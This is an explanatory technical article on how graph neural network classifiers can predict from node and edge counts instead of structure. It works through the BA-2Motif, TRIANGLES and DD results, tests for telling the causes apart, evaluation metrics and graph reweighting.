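# Size shortcuts in graph classification: predicting from node and edge counts instead of structure

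## How a graph classifier can read size instead of structure

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. A molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a discussion thread as a graph with participants as nodes and an edge between any two who replied to each other. Graph classification assigns one label to a whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations or what kind of forum a thread came from. A program learns the task from labelled examples, and researchers then score it on graphs they held back from training.

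Graphs in a dataset usually vary in size, and size often correlates with the label. If the mutagenic molecules in a training set happen to be larger, a classifier can score well by using the number of atoms and ignoring the pattern of bonds between them. This rule fails on data in which the large molecules are harmless. Classifiers can also fail on large graphs for other reasons, and much of the difficulty of the subject is in distinguishing these causes.

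### Message passing and readouts

The usual classifier is a graph neural network (GNN). It gives every node a vector of numbers, at first just the node's own features (the type of atom, say), and then updates all the vectors over several layers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*, write one layer as

$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\left(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\left(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\right)$$

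where $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$ and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. In words: collect the neighbours' vectors, boil them down to one, and merge the result with the node's own vector. This is message passing. After $k$ layers a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ steps of it and on nothing further away.

Labeling the whole graph takes one more step, the readout, which combines all the node vectors into one by taking their sum, mean or maximum. An ordinary classifier then predicts the label from that vector.

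The choice between sum, mean and maximum matters, and Xu and colleagues worked out why. A node's neighbours form a multiset, a collection in which the same element may occur several times. A sum can keep the whole multiset, a mean keeps only the proportions of its elements, and a maximum keeps only which elements occur at all. They built the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) around the sum:

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{MLP}\left((1+\epsilon)\, h_v^{(k-1)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{(k-1)}\right)$$

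Here MLP is a small ordinary neural network and $\epsilon$ is a fixed or learned number. They proved that this design can tell apart any two graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can, and that no message-passing GNN can do better. The test is a classical procedure that repeatedly relabels nodes according to their neighbours' labels. GIN has since been a common baseline.

A readout that can distinguish any two multisets must also distinguish ten identical nodes from eleven. This sensitivity to counts is part of what makes GIN expressive, so removing it entirely would make GIN less expressive.

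### When size is a shortcut and when it is the answer

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification* (Sui, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives a chemical example. Certain groups of atoms, such as nitrogen dioxide, make a molecule mutagenic. Most mutagenic molecules in the training data also contain carbon rings, so a GNN can learn to predict from the rings even though they don't make a molecule mutagenic. It then does well on test molecules from the same source and badly on a collection where the harmless molecules have the rings.

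A size shortcut is the same kind of error with a count in place of the ring. The classifier learns to predict the label from the number of nodes or edges when structure or features actually determine it. If the task is to flag unusually long threads, the count does determine the label, and a classifier that uses it has made no mistake. On some standard molecular and social datasets, size may well be part of what the label means, so calling its use a shortcut assumes an error that has not been shown. Accuracy on the original data cannot settle such a case. The answer depends on whether the link between count and label would survive if someone collected the graphs differently, and judging that takes knowledge of the chemistry or the forum.

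### How the counts reach the output

In the simplest setting, a graph has $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, and every node's only feature is the number 1. We leave out the learned weights for now.

Before the first layer, every node holds a 1, so a sum readout returns $n$, the number of nodes. In the first layer, each node sums its neighbours' ones to get its degree, the number of edges that meet at it. Summing the degrees counts every edge twice, once from each end, so a sum readout returns $2m$, where $m$ is the number of edges. A mean readout returns the average degree, $2m/n$, and a maximum readout returns the largest degree.

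| Readout | Before the first layer | After one layer of summing |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $n$ | $2m$ |
| Mean | 1 | $2m/n$ |
| Maximum | 1 | largest degree |

GIN also adds each node's own vector, scaled by $1+\epsilon$, to the sum over its neighbours, so the total after one layer is $(1+\epsilon)n + 2m$. In the version Xu and colleagues propose for classifying whole graphs, the classifier receives the concatenated readouts of all layers, including the input. It therefore gets $n$ and $(1+\epsilon)n + 2m$ as separate numbers, from which a linear layer can compute any weighted combination of node and edge counts. The learned weights can distort or suppress these counts, but they can also pass them through.

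Replacing the sum readout with a mean or maximum changes how size information reaches the classifier and may weaken it, but need not remove it. The mean does remove size when a large graph just repeats a smaller one, since two copies of a graph side by side have the same mean as one. Real graphs seldom grow this way, and their average degree can change with size. A tree (a connected graph without cycles) on $n$ nodes has $n-1$ edges, so its average degree is $2 - 2/n$, which rises towards 2 as the tree grows. In a random graph where each pair of nodes has the same chance $p$ of an edge, the expected average degree is $p(n-1)$, which grows linearly with $n$. The maximum can also depend on size. In networks where new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges, the highest degree grows roughly with the square root of $n$.

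### A worked example: BA-2Motif

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced BA-2Motif, a small synthetic dataset that researchers use to test methods for explaining GNN predictions. Each graph consists of a random base with a small subgraph, called a motif, attached to it. The base follows the Barabási–Albert model, in which nodes arrive one at a time and tend to attach to nodes that already have many edges. The motif is either a five-node "house" (a square with a roof) or a five-node cycle, and it determines the graph's label. The GNN is meant to learn to recognise the motif's shape.

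Simple arithmetic suggests that a classifier could separate the two classes by edge count alone, without recognizing a house. Each graph has 25 nodes, 20 in the base and five in the motif. If each new node in the base attaches by one edge, the base is a tree with 19 edges. One more edge joins it to the motif. The house has six edges and the cycle has five, so a house graph should have 26 edges and a cycle graph 25.

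The construction implies 26 edges per graph in one class and 25 in the other, and the published figures roughly match these totals but do not confirm them for every graph. The 2020 paper gives 800 graphs in its text, but 1,000 graphs with 51,392 edges in its table. Software commonly lists each edge twice, once per direction, in which case 1,000 graphs split evenly between 26 and 25 edges would have 51,000 listed edges. Debian's *ba2motif_dataset.py*, a file from the PyTorch Geometric library, agrees, with an average of about 51.0 listed edges per graph, but it downloads a finished dataset instead of generating one, so it does not establish the edge count for either class. Two later papers, *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (2024) and *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026), both report an average of 25.48 edges, which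 is 20 fewer over the whole dataset than the construction implies. If each missing edge came from a different house graph and nothing else deviated, edge count alone would still give the right label for about 98% of the graphs.

In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a three-layer GIN with the constant feature 1 and a sum readout was trained on 800 of these graphs and reached 100% accuracy on 200 test graphs. This set-up is almost exactly the one in the derivation above. After one layer, the sum of degrees is 52 for a house graph and 50 for a cycle graph, so the network could have reached a perfect score by recognising houses, by using a threshold at 51, or by some blend of the two.

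Comparing architectures also does not show whether a network is counting edges or recognising the house. The 2024 paper on the interaction index reports 100% for GIN, 97% for a graph convolutional network and 41% for a graph attention network. A graph attention network replaces each node's vector with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. If all nodes start with the same features, averaging leaves their vectors identical, so the network cannot detect degrees, which would explain its failure. But a network that cannot detect degrees can neither count edges nor recognise a house, so the failure shows only that the label depends on the edges in some way. More generally, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks* that different graph architectures can solve the same task perfectly while following different labelling rules.

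The interaction-index paper also uses a related dataset, BA-HouseGrid, which replaces the cycle with a three-by-three grid, and its two classes appear to differ more in size. The grid has nine nodes and twelve edges. Attached to a 20-node tree, it makes a graph of 29 nodes and 32 edges, compared with 25 and 26 for a house graph. The reported averages of 26.97 nodes and 28.95 edges both match this construction if about 49% of the graphs contain a grid. In that case, the node count alone is enough to predict the label.

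If the size of the base in BA-2Motif varies, the edge count alone no longer separates the classes, but the number of edges minus the number of nodes, $m - n$, still does at every size. A tree plus a house always has one more edge than it has nodes, while a tree plus a cycle has equally many. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, generated their own variant with 23.70 nodes on average, so their bases cannot all have the same size. They list 48.40 edges per graph, which is 24.20 if the figure counts both directions. The average of $m - n$ is then exactly 0.50, as expected when half the graphs belong to each class.

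Groß and colleagues chose their datasets with RINGS, a screening framework that requires, among other things, that the task not be solvable from node features alone. They list BA-2Motif as passing, but the features in their variant encode each node's degree. A model that adds up degrees without seeing which nodes are neighbours can compute $2m - 2n$, which is 2 for a house graph and 0 for a cycle graph, so the variant should fail that requirement.

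None of this proves that trained networks count, and Groß and colleagues give some evidence that theirs does not. Their B-cos network is a GIN whose prediction splits exactly into contributions from single nodes. The five nodes with the largest contributions overlapped with the five motif nodes at a Jaccard score (shared nodes divided by all nodes in either set) of 0.84. A counting rule would probably favour the high-degree hubs, most of which are in the tree, so it is unlikely to produce a score that high. For an ordinary GIN with the same perfect accuracy, two standard explanation methods gave 0.57 and 0.54. The lower scores could mean that the ordinary network relies partly on counts, or just that the explanation methods are poor. Groß and colleagues caution that agreement with the known motif measures how plausible an explanation is, which may differ from how well it matches what the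 network computes.

### Why training may settle on the count

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn the simplest pattern that fits the training data, even when a more complicated one is correct. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) applies the idea to graphs whose nodes are patches of a handwritten digit image. Some patches correlate with the label without being part of the digit, and GNNs tend to exploit them because they are easy to tell apart.

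Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) give a mathematical account in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For very wide networks, this kernel stays fixed during training, and the error splits into independent directions. The error remaining along direction $i$ after time $t$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of that direction, so the network learns faster along directions with larger eigenvalues.

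They then analyse the simplest kind of network, a linear one, on data that fall into clusters. Cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and is centred at $\mu_k$. Directions that point towards the heavily populated clusters have larger eigenvalues. If 95% of the training examples carry the shortcut, the network learns it first.

More surprising is that the imbalance survives after training has converged. When the centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight on cluster $k$ has the size

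$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance inside the clusters. Take two clusters with centres at distance 1 from the origin, one with 90% of the data and the other with 10%. If the variance is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five to one. If the variance is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91, and the advantage has nearly gone. So it takes both a dominant cue and some scatter in the data for the shortcut to keep its hold. Lim and colleagues also show that the effect can persist when a debiasing method restrains the network's margin, the distance between its outputs and the decision boundary, which earlier work had treated as the main culprit.

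The study's experiments use five image datasets, including digits with a coloured patch and birds against water or land, and no graphs. Its larger networks are a two-layer network and the image network ResNet-18. Applying the result to node counts is therefore an extrapolation, and an imperfect one. The same analysis implies that when two clusters lie close together, the direction that separates them has a small eigenvalue, and the network learns it slowly. In BA-2Motif the two sums are 52 and 50. That difference is trivial to compute but small relative to the totals, and it isn't obvious that gradient descent would find it sooner than the shape. The theory fits much better when one class is typically three times as large as the other.

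### Three reasons for failing on larger graphs

When a GNN does well on small graphs and badly on large ones, one possible explanation is that it learned a count rule, predicting positive for large graphs. The rule fails if large graphs are no longer mostly positive in the new data. Statisticians call this change in the link between a cue and the label a concept shift. A count rule also makes errors on graphs of familiar size once the correlation changes, and it will score well on large test graphs if most of them are positive.

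The nodes' neighbourhoods may also have changed. In a random graph where each pair of nodes has a 30% chance of an edge, a node has about 6 neighbours when the graph has 20 nodes and about 30 when it has 100. A network trained only on the small graphs had no examples of nodes with 30 neighbours, so its training did not determine how it should handle them. A node's $d$-pattern is the information about its neighbourhood that is available to a GNN with $d$ layers. If the rule that links graphs to labels is unchanged, this change in the inputs is a covariate shift.

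Finally, the numbers inside the network may fall outside the range it was trained on, even if training covered every type of neighbourhood. With a sum readout, ten times as many nodes of the same kinds produce a vector ten times as large, so a final classifier trained on totals around 50 now receives 500. Networks built from the common ReLU unit are piecewise linear, so they extrapolate in a straight line far outside the training data. For a task such as counting triangles, the correct answer also moves out of the training range.

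These explanations can all hold at once, but they call for different remedies, so it is worth finding out which ones apply. A higher score after replacing the sum with a mean does not show which ones apply, because the mean both removes the raw node count and shrinks the activations.

### Tests that separate them

The easiest check is a count-only baseline, a simple classifier trained on only $n$ and $m$ with the same training and test graphs as the GNN. If it does no better than guessing, a count rule can hardly explain the GNN's success. If it comes close to the GNN, the shortcut is available, but this doesn't show that the GNN uses it. The baseline needs both counts as input and must be able to combine them. On the variant by Groß and colleagues, a rule based only on the edge count would miss $m - n$ and wrongly suggest that there is no shortcut. A structure-agnostic baseline, which is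 given the node features but not which nodes are neighbours, tests whether the label needs the edges at all. A dataset can pass this check and still fail the count-only one, as BA-2Motif with constant features should.

A size-matched sample tests the trained network itself. Both classes in the sample have the same distribution of node and edge counts, all within the sizes seen in training. A rule that uses only these counts drops to chance on such a sample, while a network that responds to structure keeps its accuracy. The neighbourhoods and activations still resemble those seen in training, so changes in them cannot explain a drop in accuracy, provided that the matching has not left only atypical graphs.

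Classes cannot always be matched on node and edge counts after a dataset is built. In BA-2Motif, no house graph shares both counts with any cycle graph, if the construction recipe holds. Equalising them would require adding an edge to the tree in every cycle graph, which would create a second cycle and so change the task. It is better to build the matching in from the start. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) does this with a dataset in which every graph contains two identical houses, and the label depends on whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold. According to the paper, neither graph size nor node counts can leak the label, because every graph in both classes contains exactly two motifs.

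Padding means adding nodes that don't affect the label and checking whether the prediction changes. On BA-2Motif, it can distinguish a network that uses a threshold on edges from one that uses $m - n$. Adding a leaf to a cycle graph gives it 26 edges, the same as a house graph, so the first network would change its answer. The second would not, because the leaf adds one node and one edge. Adding an isolated node to a house graph keeps the edge count at 26 but lowers $m - n$ from 1 to 0, so only the second network would err. A network that recognises the house should classify both padded graphs correctly.

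The kind of padding matters because it can cause the other two problems. A leaf raises the degree of the node it is attached to. An isolated node leaves existing neighbourhoods unchanged but adds a node of degree zero, which the network may never have seen. A separate copy of an ordinary base tree is more neutral, provided the training graphs vary enough in size to allow it. Padding gradually also helps to separate the possible causes. If the prediction flips while the graph is still well within the range of training sizes, that suggests a count rule. If it stays correct until the graph is larger than any in the training data, the problem is more likely to be in the activations.

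The same test can also serve as an attack. If a classifier relies on counts, anyone who can add nodes can change its output without changing whatever the label depends on. Filler replies in a thread or dummy accounts in a payment network are easy to add. An attacker has fewer options with molecules because chemical valency restricts which changes are possible, as Sui and colleagues note in discussing graph edits in general.

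### Splitting a dataset by size, and scoring the result

The most common experiment is the small-to-large split. Researchers sort one dataset by number of nodes, train on the smaller graphs (the lower half, say) and test on the largest ones (perhaps the top tenth). This needs no new data and imitates a real situation in which labels for small graphs are easier to get. But the split changes the counts, the neighbourhoods and the range of activations together, so a poor result by itself cannot be attributed to any one of them.

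Splitting a dataset by graph size usually changes the class balance too, which makes accuracy misleading. Suppose positives are more common among large graphs, and a test set of 100 large graphs contains 90 positives. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 90%. Another classifier that gets 72 of the 90 positives and 8 of the 10 negatives right has clearly learned something, but its accuracy is only 80%.

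Two other measures are common. Write TP and TN for the numbers of correctly labelled positives and negatives, FP for negatives wrongly labelled positive, and FN for positives that the classifier missed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives found), which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four numbers:

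$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for no association and −1 for total disagreement. If the classifier predicts the same class for every graph, the formula is undefined and the value is set to 0 by convention.

F1 does not solve the problem in this example. With the more common class as the positive one, the constant classifier scores 0.95 and the better one 0.88. Treating the rarer class as positive reverses the order, with 0 for the constant classifier and 0.44 for the better one. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows which class it refers to, or whether it averages over both. MCC does not depend on that choice, and is 0 for the constant classifier and 0.41 for the better one.

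MCC depends on class balance, which can make comparisons between test sets misleading. A classifier that is right on 80% of the positives and 80% of the negatives has an MCC of 0.60 if the classes are equally common, but only 0.41 if the ratio is nine to one. MCC can therefore fall by that much between a balanced set of small graphs and a nine-to-one set of large ones even if the network's accuracy on each class is unchanged. Scoring the small graphs again on a subsample with the same nine-to-one balance would show how much of the fall is not due to class balance.

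## Counting triangles in small and large graphs

The number of triangles in a graph depends on which nodes are neighbours, but the numbers of nodes and edges are enough for a fair guess, since a graph with many edges between few nodes usually contains many triangles. Knyazev, Taylor and Amer (2019), in *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, created a triangle-counting dataset called TRIANGLES, with small graphs for training and larger ones for testing.

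The training set has 30,000 graphs of 4 to 25 nodes. The label is the number of triangles, with ten possible values. One test set of 5,000 graphs resembles the training set, and another 5,000 graphs have up to 100 nodes. A one-line formula gives the exact count, $\text{trace}(A^3)/6$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbours). The diagonal of $A^3$ counts the three-step walks that return to their starting node, and each triangle produces six of them, from three starting points in two directions. The task is much harder for GNNs, so Knyazev and colleagues gave every node its degree as an input feature, encoded one-hot (a row of zeros with a single 1 at the position of the degree).

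They were mainly interested in attention over nodes. A small subnetwork gives each node a weight, and the weights in a graph add up to 1. The main network multiplies each node's vector by its weight and drops the nodes whose weight falls below a threshold. For counting triangles, the ideal weights are known. A node $i$ that belongs to $T_i$ triangles should have weight $T_i/\sum_j T_j$, which is zero for nodes in no triangle.

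The subnetwork can learn its weights from the task alone or with the true weights as extra supervision. In a weakly supervised variant, Knyazev and colleagues first train a network without attention, then delete each node in turn and use the change in output as that node's target weight. They also supply the true weights directly, as an upper bound. The networks are a graph convolutional network (GCN), GIN, and ChebyGIN, which combines GIN with an older design in which a single layer gathers information from nodes several steps away.

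| Network | Accuracy on familiar sizes (%) | Accuracy on the larger test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attention | 46 | 23 |
| GIN, no attention | 50 | 22 |
| ChebyGIN, no attention | 66 | 30 |
| ChebyGIN, unsupervised attention | 67 | 26 |
| ChebyGIN, weakly supervised attention | 68 | 30 |
| GIN, supervised attention | 49 | 22 |
| ChebyGIN, supervised attention | 88 | 48 |
| GIN, true weights supplied | 94 | 85 |
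| ChebyGIN, true weights supplied | 99.8 | 99.4 |

Without attention, all three networks lose about half their accuracy or more on the test set with larger graphs. The loss may be worse on graphs that are actually larger than the training graphs, because the paper lists the test sizes as 4 to 100 nodes. If this test set covers that range evenly, 23% of its graphs are no bigger than the training graphs. GIN would get half of those right and about 14% of the rest, compared with 10% for always giving the same answer if the ten labels are equally common.

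### Guessing the number of triangles from $n$ and $m$

A network might reach 50% on familiar sizes using only the numbers of nodes and edges. Knyazev and colleagues report no count-only baseline, and they don't describe how they drew the edges or how the counts relate to the labels. The data are public, so anyone could test this. Without that test, random graphs give a rough idea. The calculations below are not from the paper, and they assume that every pair of nodes has the same chance $p$ of an edge.

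There are $\binom{n}{3}$ ways to choose three nodes, and each choice forms a triangle with probability $p^3$, so the expected number of triangles is

$$E[T] = \binom{n}{3} p^3$$

With 20 nodes and 38 edges, 38 of the 190 possible pairs have an edge, so $p = 0.2$ and the formula gives $1140 \times 0.008 \approx 9.1$. With 100 nodes and 190 edges, $p$ is only 0.038, but there are 161,700 ways to choose three nodes, and the result is again about 9.1. The two graphs have the same average degree, 3.8. Writing $d$ for the average degree and substituting $p = d/(n-1)$ shows why they agree:

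$$E[T] = \frac{d^3}{6}\left(1 - \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\right)$$

The bracket is almost 1 for all but the smallest graphs, so the expected number of triangles in a random graph depends on the average degree and hardly at all on size.

A rule based on edges alone would therefore fail badly on the larger graph. A 20-node graph with 190 edges is complete and has 1,140 triangles. A network that had learned only how triangles increase with edges in 20-node graphs would overestimate the larger graph's count by a factor of more than a hundred (or, if limited to ten labels, would always choose the highest). A rule based on $2m/n$ would carry over to the larger graph.

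The edge-only rule doesn't fit the training data well either. A graph with 20 edges has about ten triangles on average if it has 10 nodes, but fewer than one if it has 25. Since the training graphs range from 4 to 25 nodes, training should push a network to use both node and edge counts. The network may still learn the wrong formula, because many functions of $n$ and $m$ are close to $d^3/6$ up to 25 nodes but far from it at 100.

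In the 20-node example, fixing the number of edges at exactly 38 lowers the expected number of triangles slightly, to 8.5, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. The most likely number of triangles has a probability of about 0.15, so the best guess from the node and edge counts is right about one time in seven.

The number of triangles is easier to guess from node and edge counts in smaller graphs. With 10 nodes and 16 edges, the mean number of triangles is 4.7 and the standard deviation is 1.7, so the best guess is right almost one time in four. In the smallest graphs, the node and edge counts can determine the number of triangles exactly. A graph with 4 nodes and 5 edges always has two triangles, and one with 5 nodes and 9 edges always has seven. Guesses are also more accurate when the expected number is low, since a graph with one expected triangle has exactly one a little over a third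 of the time. Averaged over all training sizes, the accuracy of these guesses would still probably be well below 50%, so GIN is likely using something besides node and edge counts.

### What else the network can use

The degree features are an obvious candidate. For a graph with 20 nodes and 40 edges, a standard approximation for random graphs with given degrees gives about 4.5 expected triangles if every node has four neighbours, and about 10.7 if half the nodes have two neighbours and half have six. The approximation is crude for graphs this small, but it correctly predicts more triangles when degrees are uneven, because nodes with many neighbours tend to link to each other and form triangles. A structure-agnostic baseline could detect this difference from the list of degrees, so a network can beat every rule based on $n$ and $m$ without recognising triangles.

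GIN may have had few alternatives to using graph size, because it can't distinguish graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test can't. That test can't distinguish a ring of six nodes, which contains no triangles, from two separate triangles. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on for any number of layers. Irregular random graphs are seldom indistinguishable in this way, so this limit doesn't rule out exact counts for most of TRIANGLES, but the network has to infer them from the pattern of degrees around each node.

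On TRIANGLES, an estimate from degrees may be close to the best that GIN can do. The word "shortcut" may therefore not quite fit, because it suggests that GIN could have learned a correct rule.

A network that reacts to the loss of edges, wherever they are, could produce the published deletion scores without responding to triangles. When Knyazev and colleagues deleted single nodes from graphs given to networks without attention, the output tended to change more for nodes that belonged to triangles. They measure this by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen triangle node gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other node, and the values for the three networks are 77% to 79%. Ranking nodes by degree alone would do at least as well in random graphs, with an AUC of about 87% in the 20-node example and about 80% in the 100-node example. This is because nodes with more neighbours are more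 likely to lie in a triangle. In the 20-node example, the chance is 20% for a node with two neighbours and 89% for a node with five.

### Why 100 nodes are harder than 20

On TRIANGLES, the networks end with a maximum readout instead of a sum, so they lack the most direct way to pass a total to the output. The maximum also makes counting difficult, because two separate copies of a graph have twice as many triangles as one copy but the same maximum over their nodes. A network with this readout can count triangles only if some node's vector already summarises the whole graph.

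In a small graph, a single node's features might reflect nearly all the triangles. GIN has three layers here, and with an average degree of 3.8, three steps from a node cover almost all of a 20-node graph. In a 100-node graph, three steps reach at most about 74 nodes on average, and fewer when paths overlap. The maximum over nodes then describes some well-connected region and misses triangles elsewhere, so GIN could fail on larger graphs even if it hadn't relied on node or edge counts. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, though, because ChebyGIN reaches up to six steps in a single layer and keeps about the same fraction of its accuracy as GIN (45% against 44%).

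Neighbourhoods also change, even when degrees don't. Two neighbours of the same node share an edge with probability 0.2 in the 20-node graph and 0.038 in the 100-node graph. A network trained on the small graphs learned what a degree pattern implies when triangles are common around every node. At 100 nodes, the same pattern implies fewer triangles per node, spread over more nodes.

A second dataset in the paper, COLORS, isolates another problem. Each node is red, green or blue, the label is the number of green nodes, and the edges don't affect it. Training graphs again have 4 to 25 nodes, while test graphs have up to 200. With a sum readout, GIN's accuracy falls from 96% to 71% on the larger graphs, though the result varies widely between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points).

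The sum readout suits this task, and an ideal network would give each green node a value of 1 and every other node a value of 0. Suppose training leaves the other nodes at 0.01 each. With 15 of them, the total error is 0.15, which rounding removes, but with 190 it is 1.9, which makes the rounded answer wrong by two. The network has learned the correct rule but still fails on large graphs because the readout adds up errors that were too small for training to correct. This failure is avoidable, since the accuracy of ChebyNet, the design that ChebyGIN builds on, falls only from 100% to 93%. However, when the test graphs also contain colours absent from training, ChebyNet falls to 15% and GIN to 26%.

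### Removing the irrelevant nodes

When given the true attention weights, ChebyGIN scores 99.8% on graphs of familiar sizes and 99.4% on larger ones, so almost all of the drop in accuracy disappears. This suggests that larger graphs are hard because of the nodes that lie in no triangle. In the random-graph example, these make up about 40% of the nodes at $n=20$ and 78% at $n=100$. Knyazev and colleagues show a test graph with 93 nodes and six triangles. Six triangles have at most 18 distinct corners, so removing all the nodes outside the triangles brings the graph within the range of training sizes.

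The result doesn't identify the cause, because removing the irrelevant nodes restores familiar counts and activations and also brings the neighbourhoods closer to those seen in training. A network that used a count rule would recover, and so would one that failed only because the neighbourhoods were unfamiliar.

A further problem with the 99.4% is that the weights themselves reveal the number of triangles. Each triangle has three corners, so the values $T_i$ add up to three times the number of triangles, $3T$, and a node in exactly one triangle has the weight $1/(3T)$. According to the paper's formula, the network multiplies the vectors of the kept nodes by these weights, so it could work out the number of triangles from a single such node, at any graph size, without examining the structure.

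Even a list of which nodes to keep would reveal a lot about the number of triangles, since the number of kept nodes rises with it. The pair therefore shows that ChebyGIN can use near-complete information about triangles in graphs of any size. It is weaker evidence that irrelevant nodes are the only thing preventing an ordinary network from getting the right answer.

The supervised version is a fairer test because the network has to predict the weights itself on new graphs. ChebyGIN reaches 88% on familiar sizes and 48% on larger ones, compared with 66% and 30% without attention. These gains of 22 and 18 points are similar, so much of the improvement comes from counting better at every size. The predicted weights have an AUC of 96%, but the network still miscounts more than half the large graphs. Supervision does not help GIN, which scores 49% and 22%, and weak supervision leaves ChebyGIN's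 scores about the same as without attention. The weak supervision result is unsurprising because the target weights come from a network with the same weakness.

### The same study on proteins and research networks

Knyazev and colleagues also split three standard datasets by graph size. Each graph in COLLAB represents one researcher's network of collaborators and is labeled with one of three areas of physics. Graphs in PROTEINS and DD represent proteins, labeled as enzymes or non-enzymes. The number after each dataset name below is the size of the largest training graph. Accuracies are percentages on the test graphs.

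| Split | Training graphs (nodes) | Test graphs (nodes) | Maximum readout only | Unsupervised attention | Weakly supervised attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLLAB-35 | 500 (32–35) | 4,500 (32–492) | 65.9 | 65.7 | 67.0 |
| PROTEINS-25 | 500 (4–25) | 613 (6–620) | 74.4 | 75.6 | 76.2 |
| DD-200 | 462 (30–200) | 716 (201–5,748) | 29.7 | 51.9 | 54.3 |
| DD-300 | 500 (30–300) | 678 (30–5,748) | 72.7 | 77.2 | 78.4 |

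The paper gives no scores for these networks on held-out graphs of training size, so it isn't clear whether they did worse on the larger graphs in COLLAB and PROTEINS. In COLLAB, nodes have no features, so the network again receives one-hot degrees, with 492 positions for degrees from 0 to 491. No node in a training graph of 35 people can have more than 34 neighbours, so the remaining positions are always zero during training and their weights get no training signal from the labels. The researcher at the centre of each graph is a neighbour of everyone else in it, so every test graph with more than 35 nodes activates at least one of these untrained inputs. This covariate shift at the first layer would harm even a network that did not rely on graph size.

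On DD-200, accuracy is 29.7%, far worse than random guessing between the two classes. One explanation is that the features associated with enzymes among small proteins are associated with non-enzymes among large ones. The other is that the network mostly predicts one class, and the proportions of the classes differ between small and large proteins.

The class totals make the second explanation quite plausible. DD contains 691 enzymes and 487 non-enzymes. A network that calls every test protein a non-enzyme scores 29.7% if 213 of the 716 test proteins are non-enzymes. The other 274 non-enzymes would then make up 59% of the 462 training proteins, which would make "non-enzyme" a sensible default. Always answering "enzyme" can't produce this score, because it would require 478 enzymes in a training set of 462 graphs. The score therefore doesn't require a reversal, only a shift from mostly non-enzymes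 to mostly enzymes as proteins get larger.

This could still be a size shortcut. Every test protein in DD-200 is larger than every training protein, so a network with a simple size threshold would predict the same class for all of the test proteins, as would one that defaults to the majority class. The MCC would be zero in both cases, and telling them apart would require a size-matched sample.

The maximum readout is a third possible cause of the same behaviour. The largest value in each position of the vector tends to increase with the number of nodes in the graph. Very large proteins may therefore all have similar vectors and fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary.

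The networks can't all have been giving one constant answer, because their scores have a standard deviation of 4.9 points over repeated runs. DD-200 uses every protein in the collection and always puts the same ones in the test set, so a constant answer would score the same each time. Most of the networks may still have been close to giving a constant answer.

Attention raises the score by more than 20 points, to around 50%. It may do so by discarding nodes until large proteins resemble small ones, but any change that makes the network predict "enzyme" more often would also raise the score on this test set. On DD-300, where the test set also includes small proteins, the gain is 5 to 6 points, which is probably a better estimate of what attention contributes.

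### Reweighting the training graphs

OOD-GNN, a method that Haoyang Li and colleagues proposed in 2021, weights whole training graphs instead of individual nodes, as attention does. (OOD stands for out of distribution, meaning data unlike the training data.) It tries to rebalance the training set so that irrelevant cues no longer occur together with relevant ones.

The method begins with an ordinary GNN that turns each training graph into a vector $z$. It then looks for weights, one per training graph, that make the components of $z$ statistically independent of each other. Removing correlation isn't enough for this. If $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ have zero correlation although one determines the other. OOD-GNN therefore passes each component through a set of random Fourier features, which are cosine waves of the form

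$$h(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x + \phi)$$

with the frequency $\omega$ and the shift $\phi$ drawn at random. Two components are independent if no function of one correlates with any function of the other, and a handful of random waves gives a cheap approximation to checking all functions. The method adjusts the graph weights $w$ to minimise the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs of components $a$ and $b$:

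$$\min_w \sum_{a<b} \left\lVert \widehat{\text{Cov}}_w\big(h(z_a),\, h'(z_b)\big) \right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $h$ and $h'$ are two sets of random waves, and the double bars denote the sum of squares over all combinations of them. The network then trains on the loss with these weights applied. This changes the vectors, so the method finds new weights and repeats. Because each step uses only a small batch of graphs, the method also keeps a running summary of earlier batches to make the weights consistent.

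Suppose 100 training graphs include 40 small ones with few triangles, 40 large ones with many, 10 small ones with many and 10 large ones with few. Size alone predicts the label correctly for 80% of them. If each graph in the first two groups has a weight of 0.625 and each graph in the other two has a weight of 2.5, every group has a total weight of 25. Size then predicts the label no better than chance in the weighted data, so the network has to use other features.

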